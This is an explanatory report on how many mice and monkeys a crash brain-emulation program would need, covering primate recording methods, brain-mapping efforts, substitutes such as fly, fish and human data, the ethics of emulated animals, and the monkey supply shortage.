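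Monkey experiments also provide a check on brain scans. Diffusion MRI is the only way to trace long connections in a living person, and it infers the path of nerve fibres from the movement of water. *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* describes this method as only modestly informative when compared directly with tracers. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping brain-wide excitatory projectome of primate prefrontal cortex at submicron resolution*, applied both methods to macaques and found good agreement, with one large exception. The scans showed a pathway from the side of the frontal lobe to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but no labelled axon ran the whole way. The pathway probably passes through intermediate neurons, whereas a model built from scans alone would connect the two regions directly.

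### The case for going straight from mice to people

Zanichelli and colleagues, who had no room to cover monkeys, expect a successful mouse emulation to trigger large investments in human-scale emulation. They warn that mice are not miniature humans, noting that a person with a mouse's eyesight would be legally blind, but they do not require a monkey emulation before going further.

The best argument for skipping monkeys is that researchers can study many of the relevant differences in people. Loomba and colleagues discovered the enlarged inhibitory network in human tissue that surgeons had removed to reach tumours, and would have found it without studying a macaque. Electrodes in patients can record some of the neural activity, including how neurons process a sentence, which researchers cannot study in monkeys. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one team that recorded 596 neurons in eight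 people during brain surgery, and another that recorded 685 neurons in eight people listening to speech.

Mice and primates also have much in common. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* explains that the visual areas of both form a hierarchy, with signals running up and down, and divide into two streams with similar functions. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* reports that synapses form at similar rates and at similar times after birth in mice and macaques, even though macaques live much longer. If a rule depends only on shared features, a monkey experiment would confirm what the mouse experiment had already established.

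Doctors Against Animal Experiments, a German association that wants to end all animal experiments, goes further. In the title of one of its own articles, listed in *EU Statistics on animal experimentation 2022*, it says that brain research on monkeys brings "huge suffering for monkeys, no benefit for humans". This is mainly a claim about medicine. An emulation program would use monkey data to improve predictions about human neurons, and it could do so without producing any treatments. But it would then lose the usual justification for monkey experiments, that they help patients.

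A monkey stage would also take time that a crash program might not have, because macaques mature slowly and may train for a year before yielding useful data. And a model that worked in a macaque could still fail in a person.

The direct route has a serious weakness, though. Recordings during surgery usually last 10 to 20 minutes, surgeons place the electrodes where the operation requires, and nobody can switch individual neurons on and off in these patients or later map the wiring around every recorded cell. The first thorough test of the rules on a primate brain would therefore be the human emulation itself. This is a good reason to test the rules on a few areas of monkey cortex, but a much weaker reason to emulate a whole monkey.

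### What happens to a monkey in a recording experiment

A mouse usually spends weeks or months in a recording experiment, and a macaque often spends years. Laboratories differ in the details but mostly follow the same sequence of steps.

The monkey normally arrives from a breeding colony as a juvenile or young adult. Staff first spend weeks or months using food or juice to train it to move from its cage into a primate chair, a frame with a plate around the neck. In the chair, the monkey can move its limbs but can't turn round or reach its head.

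Surgeons then anaesthetise the monkey and screw a metal post to its skull. The monkey receives painkillers. The bone needs weeks or longer to heal firmly around the screws, after which staff can lock the post to the chair to hold the head still. A neuron in visual cortex responds to only a small part of the scene, so the researchers have to know exactly where the monkey is looking. Head movements could also shift the electrodes.

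Next the monkey learns a task, such as keeping its eyes on a dot while shapes appear elsewhere on a screen. A difficult task can take a year to learn. The monkey gets a drop of water or juice for each correct response. As with mice, laboratories commonly limit what it can drink at other times, and it earns much of its daily fluid in the chair. Staff weigh the animal, set a minimum daily intake and make up any shortfall. Many laboratories also schedule periods with free access to water.

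In a second operation, the surgeon opens the skull and either permanently implants a grid of electrodes or fits a capped cylinder, called a chamber, over the hole. With a chamber, researchers lower fresh electrodes into the brain at each session. Sessions often last several hours and take place on most working days. Between sessions, staff clean the chamber and occasionally remove tissue that has grown over the opening.

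The wound around the implant never closes completely, so infection is a constant risk and can spread to the brain. Posts sometimes come loose and need another operation. Bleeding in the brain can cause weakness or seizures, and vets kill animals they can't treat. A campaigner secretly filmed monkeys with such complications at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, and the footage led to a long dispute.

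At the end of a study, most laboratories kill the monkey with an overdose of anaesthetic and examine its brain to see where the electrodes were. Some animals go to sanctuaries instead. An emulation program would have to kill any monkey whose wiring it mapped.

Calcium imaging and optogenetics would also require new genes in the monkey's neurons. Laboratories can breed mice with such genes, but in monkeys they mostly deliver them by injecting viruses into the brain. Some viruses that work in rodents do not work well in monkeys. Yan and colleagues tried three kinds in macaques. One caused widespread loss of axons and killed neurons when left in place for about a month. Another was still active after nine months but labelled few axons. Only the third traced fibres over several centimetres, after about six weeks. A program would have to use some monkeys just to develop its methods.

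People disagree about how much monkeys suffer in this work. Researchers who defend it argue that they train the animals with rewards, that a frightened or sick monkey stops performing, and that brain tissue has no pain receptors, so the monkey doesn't feel the electrodes moving through it. Critics answer that a thirsty animal with its head bolted to a chair can hardly refuse. They also object to the repeated operations and the years the monkeys spend in a laboratory.

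The researchers' argument is fairly good evidence against severe pain during sessions. It is much weaker evidence against thirst, boredom or frustration, because an animal can work steadily despite all three. The brain has no pain receptors, but the scalp, the skull's covering and the membrane beneath the bone can all hurt. Changes in weight, behaviour in the home cage and willingness to enter the chair are better indicators of welfare than the number of correct trials.

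European law treats these animals as a special case. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) attributes this to their genetic closeness to people, their highly developed social skills and their capacity to experience pain, suffering and distress.

### The International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping

The largest plan for mapping monkey brains, the International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping, is unrelated to emulation. It launched in Shanghai on 20 September 2025 and is due to run for 25 years under the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025) reports. At the launch it had nine member institutions, from Australia, China, Germany, Hungary, India, South Korea and Spain, and more than 100 individual participants from 25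 countries. American scientists have joined as individuals, but political tensions have kept American institutions out. Shanghai and the Chinese government had promised money but had not settled the amounts.

The members want to produce atlases of marmoset, macaque and human brains that list every type of cell, show which genes each type uses, and trace where the cells send their axons. They hope to learn about conditions such as stroke and Alzheimer's disease, and about what makes human thinking distinctive. They include monkeys partly because they can get human brains only through donation after death. Andrew Parker, a member at the University of Magdeburg, told Science that preserved human material will never match the anatomy that animal studies provide. Poo counts imaging facilities among China's advantages, and scientists there also face fewer regulatory barriers to invasive work on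 living monkeys.

These will be mesoscale maps, which show cell types and long-range connections but not individual synapses. The consortium's central hub is to image tissue at a resolution finer than 1,000 nanometres, which is enough to follow a sparsely labelled axon across the brain but far too coarse to trace every neuron. SYNAPSE, a group of Asian X-ray facilities taking part in the effort, aims to image a human brain at 300 nanometres. The thinnest axons measure about 50 nanometres, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the resolution needed for synapses at 10 to 20 nanometres.

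An emulation program could still use the maps to choose which areas to sample and to learn which cell types those areas contain, but the maps would not be detailed enough for even a minimal emulation. The consortium's schedule also runs until 2050, by which time a pause of a decade or two would be over.

In July 2025 more than 300 scientists published ten brain-mapping studies of species from reptiles to people, including macaques. In Xinhua's *Chinese-led international team releases landmark findings on mesoscale brain mapping research* (2025), Poo says that primate data take a long time to collect and that there is a "staggering volume" to store. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal brain cell atlas across the adult macaque lifespan*, used 23 female macaques to study how brain cells age. They analysed almost three million cell nuclei from eight brain regions. A macaque brain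 has about 13 billion cells, so the atlas sampled the equivalent of roughly 0.02 percent of one brain.

### Data for a complete monkey connectome

Mapping the synapses of a whole monkey brain would be a huge task. The table gives the size of the raw images in exabytes (millions of terabytes). The two columns with two bytes per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) mostly follow Zanichelli and colleagues. The mouse and human figures in the last column come from *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). The mouse figure at 25 nanometres and the monkey figures at 18 nanometres are conversions from the first column.

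| Brain | 10 nm, two bytes per voxel | 25 nm, two bytes per voxel | 18 nm, one byte per voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Marmoset | 11.6 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Macaque | 208 | 13.3 | 18 |
| Human | 2,000–2,800 | 128–180 | 206 |

At the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte, hard disks to store the scan data for a macaque brain would cost about $2.3 billion at the finest resolution and about $200 million at 18 nanometres. Compression could reduce both sums considerably, so a state-backed program could probably afford the storage.

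Microscopes would be a greater problem. If 40 to 50 of the newest microscopes can image a mouse brain in five years, imaging a marmoset brain in the same time would take about 500, and a macaque brain 8,000 to 10,000. A program that could image a macaque brain that quickly would already have close to a tenth of the capacity needed for a human brain.

A trial run on a marmoset would be far cheaper than one on a macaque. A marmoset's brain would produce about one-eighteenth as much data, and its cortical areas are just as densely connected. The disadvantage is that marmosets are more distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor with them lived about 43 million years ago, compared with roughly 20 million for macaques.

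### An illustrative number of monkeys

One brain of each species would be enough for a connectome, if nothing went wrong. Recording every neuron in a macaque is not feasible. The International Brain Laboratory recorded an average of 4,470 units per mouse, and at that rate, covering a macaque's 6.4 billion neurons would take 1.4 million monkeys. Even if each monkey yielded a hundred times as many units over several years, it would take 14,000.

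A program would therefore have to take samples. The figures below are arithmetic, not a forecast or anybody's plan. They are calculated by assuming that researchers record and map a small block of tissue in every cortical area, using two monkeys per area because monkey laboratories commonly repeat an experiment in a second animal. Magrou and colleagues report that the standard divisions of the cortex have 91 areas for the macaque and 117 for the marmoset.

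| What the program would sample | Calculation | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Every macaque area | 91 × 2 | 182 |
| Every marmoset area | 117 × 2 | 234 |
| Both species | 182 + 234 | 416 |
| Every macaque area, with two animals of each sex | 91 × 4 | 364 |
| Every macaque area, if one animal in three succeeds | 182 × 3 | 546 |
| Every macaque area, with three areas per animal | 182 ÷ 3 | 61 |
| Ten macaque areas, as a test of rules from mice | 10 × 2 | 20 |

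The number of areas depends on the atlas chosen. With the 143 regions of the macaque cell atlas, the figure in the first row would rise to 286. None of the rows includes structures below the cortex, animals that fail in training, or animals needed to develop viruses and surgical methods.

The samples would also be tiny. If each of the 182 macaques supplied one cubic millimetre, the total would equal just under 0.2 percent of the volume of one macaque brain. That might be enough to test a rule in every area, but it would be far too little for a macaque emulation.

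The last row is the easiest to defend. To test whether its mouse rules hold in primates, a program can start with areas that differ strongly, such as primary visual and prefrontal cortex. If the predictions succeed there, studying other areas becomes less urgent. If they fail, the program would have to revise its methods before using more monkeys.

### Primate use in the European Union

In 2023, laboratories in the EU and Norway used 4,392 primates that had not been used before, according to the European Commission. Of these, 3,826 were cynomolgus monkeys, a macaque species that companies often use to test drugs. The rest included 165 rhesus monkeys, the macaque species best known from brain research, and 328 marmosets and tamarins.

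The total was 24 percent lower than in 2022 and 28 percent lower than in 2018, when it was 6,111. It had risen in both 2021 and 2022, and the Commission thinks it is too early to call the decline lasting.

A sample of 182 macaques is about 4 percent of one year's total, but it is more than the number of rhesus monkeys that all European laboratories used for the first time in 2023. Spread over ten years, the sample would add 18 macaques a year, or 11 percent of the annual number of rhesus monkeys. The marmoset sample would add 23 a year, or 7 percent of the annual number of marmosets and tamarins.

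The number of monkeys used for research is a fairer comparison than the total. Doctors Against Animal Experiments' *Animal experimentation statistics* counts 1,676 monkeys in German laboratories in 2023, 1,493 of them used for legally required tests such as toxicity studies. That leaves 183 for all other purposes. The macaque sample would equal a full year of these other uses in Germany, one of Europe's larger users of primates.

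Annual counts also don't show how long each animal spends in the laboratory. A monkey that dies after a toxicity test lasting a few weeks and one that spends eight years in a recording laboratory each count as one first use. PETA's *EU Statistics Reveal Millions of Animals Still Suffering in Laboratories* points out that the figures also leave out animals that laboratories breed but never use, and those they kill only for their tissue. A monkey killed only to map its brain's wiring would therefore probably be missing from the statistics.

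## Ways to need fewer animals

The estimates of how many mice and monkeys the program would need assume that nearly all the data come from those animals. A program could instead get some of the data from flies, fish larvae and people, and could learn more from each brain it maps. Inferring function from structure would save the most animals, because it would make most of the recordings unnecessary, but of these substitutes it has the least evidence in mammals.

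### Learning the rules in flies and fish larvae

Zanichelli and colleagues call their plan to start with worms, fish larvae and flies a "detail-first" strategy. It would replace much of the trial and error otherwise done in mice.

The Berkeley fly model is the best evidence so far that wiring can predict function. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) treats about 127,400 neurons as identical units. Each unit rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, pushing the voltage of its partners up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between them. To check that the wiring mattered, the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. Activating the sugar-sensing cells always made a feeding neuron fire with the real strengths, but did so in one run out of 100 with the shuffled ones.

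The model also made a prediction that few people would have made from the wiring diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group activated the grooming neuron strongly, and recordings from live flies confirmed this.

The model got 91 percent of 164 predictions right, but this score makes it look better than it is. In one large set of tests, the researchers switched on 106 cell types one at a time to see whether the fly extended its mouthparts. Only 14 types had this effect, so a model that always predicted no effect would have been right 92 times, or 87 percent of the time. The Berkeley model was right 101 times, including for ten of the 14 types that had the effect. Without this set of tests, its score falls to 84 percent, which is still good for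 a model with one adjustable value.

In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibitory neurons often have nothing to inhibit. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, which carry signals outside synapses, and gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically. Mouse cortex is always active and has many inhibitory neurons, so a model with these faults would probably do worse there.

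In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types and trained it to detect motion, letting the training set the neurons' properties. The neurons in the trained network behaved much like the real fly neurons measured in 26 earlier studies. This method works only if researchers know what a circuit is for, and for many areas of the mammalian brain they don't.

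Fish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can film almost the whole brain at once. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) filmed 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old larva for two hours. They held its head still, left its tail free and projected moving patterns underneath the larva. Some of the patterns responded to how strongly it swam. They turned the recording into a forecasting test, in which a computer model receives either four seconds or four minutes of activity and predicts the next 30 seconds for every neuron. The model's score is the average difference between predicted and measured activity.

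Most models predicted activity better than a baseline that held each neuron at its recent average. Aக baseline that repeated the neuron's earlier response to the same pattern was harder to beat. With four seconds of activity as input, only 53 of 120 model runs beat it at the end of the 30 seconds. Models that worked from the neurons' activity traces also gained no clear benefit from data on other neurons, even though neurons drive one another in a real brain.

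None of these models used a wiring diagram, so ZAPBench has not yet tested structure-to-function inference. The same team imaged the fish's brain with an electron microscope, and people were still correcting the tracing in March 2025. The finished map will be the first to pair whole-brain activity with whole-brain wiring in a single vertebrate. If the wiring greatly improves the forecasts, the case for inference will be much stronger. A poor result would be harder to interpret because nobody knows what score a perfect model would get, since brain activity is partly random and the microscope that recorded it took about 0.9 seconds to scan the brain, which is too slow to show individual spikes.

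After succeeding in a fish, the program would still have to move on to mammals. Researchers can buy or breed flies in which a chosen cell type responds to light, but they have no equally precise tool for mice. A reasonable first test, which would need no new mice, would be to check whether a rule from flies or fish predicts the published MICrONS mouse recordings. Replacing mice with fish larvae does not always take the work outside animal law, because European rules exempt flies but cover fish larvae once they can feed themselves.

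### More information from each brain

Researchers who map a brain with an electron microscope usually have to use other animals to learn about the receptors in its synapses or the channels that make a neuron more or less excitable. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel, can show these molecules and the wiring in the same piece of brain.

Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) developed LICONN, a method that enlarges tissue about 16-fold. They traced neurons and labelled synaptic proteins in the same mouse cortex tissue. PRISM does something similar. A team using either method would need fewer extra mice to identify synapse types.

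The direct saving is small, because wiring maps never needed many mice. Nearly all the animals in the larger estimates are for recordings. Molecular labels would save thousands of mice only if modellers could use them to work out how a neuron fires, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. They also point out that recordings alone often fail to determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. Labels might help rule out some of them.

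Researchers have used both methods only on pieces of tissue far smaller than a cubic millimetre, and can label only some of the many proteins in a synapse.

### Tissue and recordings from people

Human tissue could replace part of the monkey work, and it comes from the species the program is meant to emulate. H01, the cubic millimetre of human cortex already mapped at synaptic resolution, came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Her surgeons had to remove a healthy-looking piece of temporal cortex to reach diseased tissue underneath. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024) reports about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses in the sample, as well as rare connections in which one axon made up to about 50 synapses with the same neuron.

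The sample is only a sixth of a millimetre thick, so most axons leave it after a short distance. Nobody recorded the activity of its neurons while they were alive. The woman's epilepsy, or the drugs she took for it, may also have changed the wiring.

Researchers can keep surgical tissue alive instead of fixing it immediately. Thin slices survive for hours in an oxygenated bath and for weeks in culture, and researchers can record from connected pairs of neurons in them. Andersson and colleagues (2016) used a virus to make human neurons in cultured slices respond to light, which lets researchers perturb human neurons without doing so in a person. A slice no longer receives signals from the eyes, the body or the rest of the brain, so researchers can use it to measure how strong a human synapse is, but not to learn what the neuron does when someone recognises a face.

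Brains donated after death are better for surveying cell types than for mapping wiring, because membranes and synapses begin to break down within hours of death and hospitals can seldom preserve a brain immediately. *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (Siletti et al., 2023) measured gene activity in more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brain. A program could use such an atlas to check which human cell types have a counterpart in mice.

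Researchers depend on patients for recordings of human brain activity. Neuropixels recordings during surgery last only minutes, but implants last longer. Since 2004, paralysed volunteers have used small electrode grids in the cortex to control a computer, and some have kept the grids for years. Neuralink has implanted devices with about 1,000 electrodes since 2024. Unlike monkeys, people with implants can describe what they are thinking or trying to do. But each implant samples a tiny part of the cortex, usually in areas that control movement.

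A program could try to get both recordings and a wiring map from the same human tissue. Surgeons sometimes insert a probe into tissue they are about to remove, so a team could record from that tissue and then map its wiring. A volunteer with an implant could also agree to donate their brain after death. Either approach would come close to a human version of MICrONS. Matching the recorded spikes to particular cells would be hard, however, because a probe locates neurons only roughly. The samples would also come from only a few regions. Surgeons rarely remove primary visual cortex, one of the two most useful areas for testing whether rules learned from mice hold in primates.

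### Models that carry over from one mouse to another

A program can also reduce how much it needs to record from each new mouse. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice watching videos. A large part of the network learned features that helped predict activity in all eight mice, while smaller parts learned what was particular to each mouse and each neuron. For a new mouse, the team kept the large part unchanged and trained only the smaller ones, which took much less data.

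The network also predicted responses to moving dots and other images unlike the videos it was trained on. Researchers can use such a model to test thousands of images on a computer and show only the most informative ones to a live mouse. This shortens the time each mouse spends with its head clamped. It reduces the number of mice much less, because researchers must still put a window in each new mouse's skull before they can fit the model to it.

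The same network helped to predict the anatomical types of neurons in the MICrONS mouse and, to some extent, how they were connected, from their responses. Emulation requires predicting responses from anatomy instead. The network is also a simulation rather than an emulation, and it covers only visual cortex.

Sharing data is simpler and already works. Other groups have used recordings from the International Brain Laboratory to study how quickly neural activity fades in different brain areas, and recordings from the Allen Institute to study what neurons do when an expected picture fails to appear. Each of these groups would otherwise have had to train and operate on its own mice. The ZAPBench recording is also public, so any number of teams can test their models on data from one fish.

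A crash program would benefit less from shared data than ordinary neuroscience does, because it mostly needs data that nobody has collected. Lueckmann and colleagues note that the public data for Sensorium, a contest to predict activity in mouse visual cortex, cover less than 0.1 percent of the neurons in a mouse brain. Sharing would still matter if several countries ran programs at once, because each might otherwise collect the same recordings. But governments that see emulation as strategically important may not want to share.

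### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project promised

Supporters of brain simulation have long said it will replace laboratory animals altogether. Zanichelli and colleagues write that clinicians hope for a platform to test treatments for brain disorders quickly, so that they spend less time and money on trials in living subjects. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Anders Sandberg, describes a perfect software copy as "the ideal lab animal". Two large European projects have already tried to achieve this.

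Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss university EPFL in 2005, with IBM as a partner. In a 2009 TED talk, he said that scientists could build a human brain in ten years. One reason he gave for doing so was that they could not keep experimenting on animals forever and should put what they had learned into a working model.

The project began with many years of recordings from more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices from young rats (Markram et al., 2015, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*). The researchers reconstructed the shapes of about 1,000 of these neurons. If each rat had supplied ten neurons, the recordings would have required about 1,400 rats.

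The team used these data to build a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They had no wiring map, so an algorithm placed the synapses according to where the branches of neighbouring neurons came close together. The model reproduced several findings that the team had not used to build it. Later versions reached 4.2 million neurons, still only part of a rat's cortex. Blue Brain ended in December 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its software and models.

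The Human Brain Project was much larger, with an expected budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Markram led the proposal, which the European Commission chose as a flagship in 2013. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* describes emulated brains as a tantalising prospect at the time for scientists who wanted a low-cost way to do animal experiments. One division of the project produced new data from mouse brains because the project's modellers did not have enough to work with.

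In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and its narrow scientific focus. The project was reorganised around shared tools, and Markram lost control of it. It ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It left behind a research platform called EBRAINS, a detailed atlas of the human brain based on donated tissue, new kinds of brain-inspired computer, and personalised models that doctors are testing as an aid to epilepsy surgery. Some of this, particularly the atlas and the shared data, can spare animals.

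Neither project produced a simulated mouse or human brain that could replace a living one in an experiment. This is weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because neither had a synaptic wiring map of the brain it was modelling. It is better evidence that emulation projects need more animal data before they can replace any animals. Both projects did, and a crash program would have the same need on a larger scale.

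### Sandberg's principle of analogy

If a program succeeds, laboratories could run a mouse on a computer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) argues that the moral status of such an animal, or whether its treatment mattered for its own sake, would be uncertain. He proposes a principle of analogy, quoted by BioEdge, under which researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original "and treat it correspondingly".

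An emulation runs the same internal processes as the brain, so if those processes produce pain in a mouse, they may produce pain in the copy. Sandberg expects that people will never agree on whether software can suffer, and he sees no easy way to prove it. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he writes that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, it is cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He calls this a "better safe than sorry" strategy, because wrongly assuming that an emulation can feel would cause some inconvenience, while wrongly assuming that it feels nothing could cause a great deal of suffering.

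This creates a problem for the replacement claim. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release about Sandberg's paper, lists among his questions whether emulations are accurate enough to be useful to science and whether they can suffer. A crude model raises few ethical worries, but an emulation can stand in for a mouse only if it works very much like one, and the more it does so, the stronger the reason to treat it like a mouse.

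One way to answer Sandberg is to deny that an emulation could feel anything. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) describes the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might depend on the particular way brains convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a computer copy of the neurons and their connections would not be conscious, and emulated mice would be an excellent replacement for live ones. But Sandberg's principle is meant for people who do not know whether Mandelbaum is right, so the objection reduces the worry without removing it.

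A second answer is to change the emulation. Sandberg suggests giving it virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain. This could work well for a study of vision, but it would not work for a study of chronic pain or fear, where the suffering is part of what the researchers want to understand. Pain also affects attention, sleep and movement, so an emulated mouse without it would be less accurate in other ways too.

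The most convincing answer is that many harms to laboratory animals come from getting access to the brain. Researchers could read every neuron of an emulated mouse without opening its skull, clamping its head or making it thirsty. They could also stop an experiment and restore the mouse from a backup, which Sandberg thinks may be less bad than an ordinary death. Even someone who accepts the principle of analogy could therefore prefer an emulated mouse to a living one for most studies of perception and movement. The argument for replacing living animals is reasonably strong for those studies but weak for experiments that are meant to cause pain.

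The number of copies people run also matters. Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* mentions the hope of studying thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. Suppose a painful experiment normally uses 30 mice, and an emulated mouse has only a one-in-ten chance of being able to suffer. Running the experiment on 3,000 emulated mice would cause an expected 300 cases of suffering, ten times as many as with real mice. If copies are easy to make, a method meant to replace animals could greatly increase animal use.

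Laboratories would need rules to prevent that. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, an essay on Nick Bostrom's website, says that the differences between digital and biological subjects should offer new opportunities to do research respectfully, as well as new challenges. Chomanski is less hopeful about animals. He argues that creating emulated cats and dogs would be acceptable if everyone could be trusted to treat them justly and wrong in a world of sadists, so in the real world it depends on institutions. Existing institutions do not reassure him, because the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and there is little good evidence on how well ethics review boards protect research subjects. An emulated mouse also could not pay for protection or move elsewhere, as human emulations might. He suggests letting other people sue on its behalf and keep part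 of the damages, although this would give them a reason to hope for abuse.

A crash program would face these questions earlier than its supporters might expect. To check whether an emulated mouse is faithful, researchers would have to put it through the situations they had tested in living mice, including frightening ones. The first versions would probably be faulty, and might be distressed in ways that no real mouse is. Sandberg thinks people may start to get useful evidence about suffering in software once there is a human emulation they can ask, but the program would have run its emulated mice, and perhaps monkeys, before then.

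Animal welfare groups may not accept emulation as a replacement. Kathleen Conlee of the Humane Society of the United States told Harvard Political Review that any being able to feel pain or distress deserves moral consideration. The Humane Society and PETA also object that animals are too different from people to reveal much about human biology, and the same objection would apply to an emulated mouse. A brain emulation would not help with most safety tests, since it cannot show whether a drug damages the liver.

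### The experiments that would remain

If every substitute worked, the rules from flies and fish would hold in mammals, molecular labels would supply the missing values, and researchers could answer most questions about primates using human tissue. The program would still have to map a whole mouse brain, which might take 31 mice at the MICrONS rate of loss. It would also have to confirm the rules on mammalian neurons that it had both recorded and mapped. Testing ten brain regions in two mice each would take 60 mice if one operation in three succeeded. Together, the two tasks would take about 90 mice, not counting surplus animals from breeding or those used to develop the methods. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the total could be in the hundreds.

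The program might need no monkeys if scientists accepted human tissue and patient recordings as the test of the rules in primates. If they insisted on long recordings and perturbation in an intact brain, the ten-area test would still use about 20 macaques. Using fewer animals would not make the surgery, head restraint and months of training any easier on each one.

If none of the substitutes worked, the program would use tens of thousands of mice for recordings and several hundred macaques, and it would still not have an emulation, because it could not infer the properties of the neurons that nobody recorded. Using more animals can make up for a lack of expansion microscopy or human tissue, but not for the inability to make those inferences.

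It would therefore make sense to test inference first, on the fish with the nearly finished wiring map and on the MICrONS data, before ordering large numbers of mammals. A program trying to finish before a pause ends might not wait, because starting the mouse and monkey recordings alongside the fish work could save years. If the rules then failed, most of those animals would have died for nothing.

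## Supply of monkeys, laboratories and countries willing to host the work

A program that started monkey experiments without waiting for results from fish would need animals within a year or two. Breeders cannot increase supply that quickly, because a macaque is not ready for research until about four years after conception. Laboratories in the United States, Europe and China have struggled to buy enough monkeys since 2020, and some American institutions have begun to close or shrink their colonies.

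### How fast a macaque colony can grow

Captive female rhesus monkeys mature at two and a half to three and a half years and usually have one infant per breeding season, according to *Low incidence of inbreeding in a long-lived primate population*. *Age and sex-associated variation in the multi-site microbiome* reports that most females on Cayo Santiago, an island colony off Puerto Rico, first give birth at three or four.

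In *Multigenerational Social Housing and Group-Rearing Enhance Female Reproductive Success*, Rox, Waasdorp and colleagues (2022) analysed the records of 358 females at a Dutch primate centre. In groups where daughters stayed with their mothers, females averaged 0.74 infants a year, and 85 percent of the infants lived to age three.

At those rates, 100 breeding females produce 74 infants a year. About 37 are daughters, of whom 31 are alive at three. Suppose that daughters first give birth at four, and that 5 percent of the breeding females die or stop breeding each year (an assumption, not a figure from the Dutch records). If *F*(*t*) is the number of breeding females in year *t*, then

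*F*(*t* + 1) = 0.95 × *F*(*t*) + 0.31 × *F*(*t* − 3)

The last term counts the daughters born four years earlier, who now join the breeders. A colony that follows this rule eventually grows about 15 percent a year and doubles in just under five years. Other assumptions give longer doubling times.

| Assumption | Years to double |
|---|---|
| All daughters kept for breeding | 5 |
| The same, but 10 percent of breeding females lost each year | 6 |
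| Births and survival as in groups of unrelated females | 8 |
| A new colony that starts with adults only | 8 |
| Half the daughters sent to laboratories | 9½ |

The third row uses the Dutch centre's older system, in which staff removed the young from their mothers at 12 months. Under that system, females had only 0.47 infants a year, and 76 percent of the infants survived to age three. Keeping families together was better for the monkeys and produced more infants, so a crash program would have no reason to separate mothers and young early.

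A new colony that starts with 100 adult females shrinks to 86 before any daughters begin to breed. An established colony can grow sooner, but only if the breeder stops selling females. Males are easier to spare, because one male can father the infants of many females. Laboratories willing to use only males could therefore buy monkeys from a growing colony, though they could not study female brains.

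The calculation leaves out space, staff and fighting. Rhesus monkeys maintain a strict hierarchy through aggression, and *Factors Associated with Injury Rate and Pregnancy Success in Rhesus Macaques* describes the resulting injuries as one of the major challenges in breeding them. Inbreeding is less of a concern in a large colony. The Cayo Santiago monkeys all descend from 409 animals released in 1938, and inbreeding was still uncommon 75 years later.

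Marmosets breed much faster. *The development of a specific pathogen free (SPF) barrier colony of marmosets* reports roughly two surviving infants per female per year, from pairs formed when the animals were at least two years old. At that rate, a colony could double in about two years, which is another reason to try methods on marmosets first.

Breeding enough macaques is less of a problem than waiting for them to be ready. About 29 breeding females could supply the illustrative sample of 182 macaques over ten years. But pregnancy lasts five and a half months, the infant takes three or four years to grow up, and training can take another year. The first useful recording from an extra monkey would therefore come about five years after the decision to breed it, which is half the length of a ten-year pause.

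### The shortage after 2020

In early 2020 China banned all exports of monkeys. It had supplied 60 percent of American imports, according to Johns Hopkins University's *The Shortage of Non-Human Primates Available for Research Opens a Door*. The US National Academies' *Nonhuman Primate Models in Biomedical Research* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. American imports fell from 33,818 monkeys in the 2019 financial year to 26,728 in 2020, just as companies wanted more animals to test COVID-19 vaccines and treatments.

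Monkey imports recovered to 31,844 in 2021, mainly because Cambodia, Vietnam and Mauritius sold more. This helped drug companies more than brain researchers. About 95 percent of the imported monkeys were cynomolgus macaques, whereas most researchers with federal grants used rhesus monkeys. Imports of rhesus monkeys fell from 964 in 2019 to 80 in 2021.

Neuroscientists told their federal funder that the price of a rhesus monkey had risen from $8,000 to $24,000, and another federal institute reported that the price of cynomolgus monkeys had risen to six times its earlier level. Grants did not rise to match, because NIH had for years capped a project's direct costs at $500,000 a year.

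The National Academies surveyed 273 federally funded researchers, and 64 percent reported trouble getting monkeys. More than half of the grants they described had used fewer animals than planned. These researchers stood to benefit from a bigger supply, but orders also show a shortage. In 2021 the national primate research centres could meet only a third of 5,300 requests for macaques never used in an experiment.

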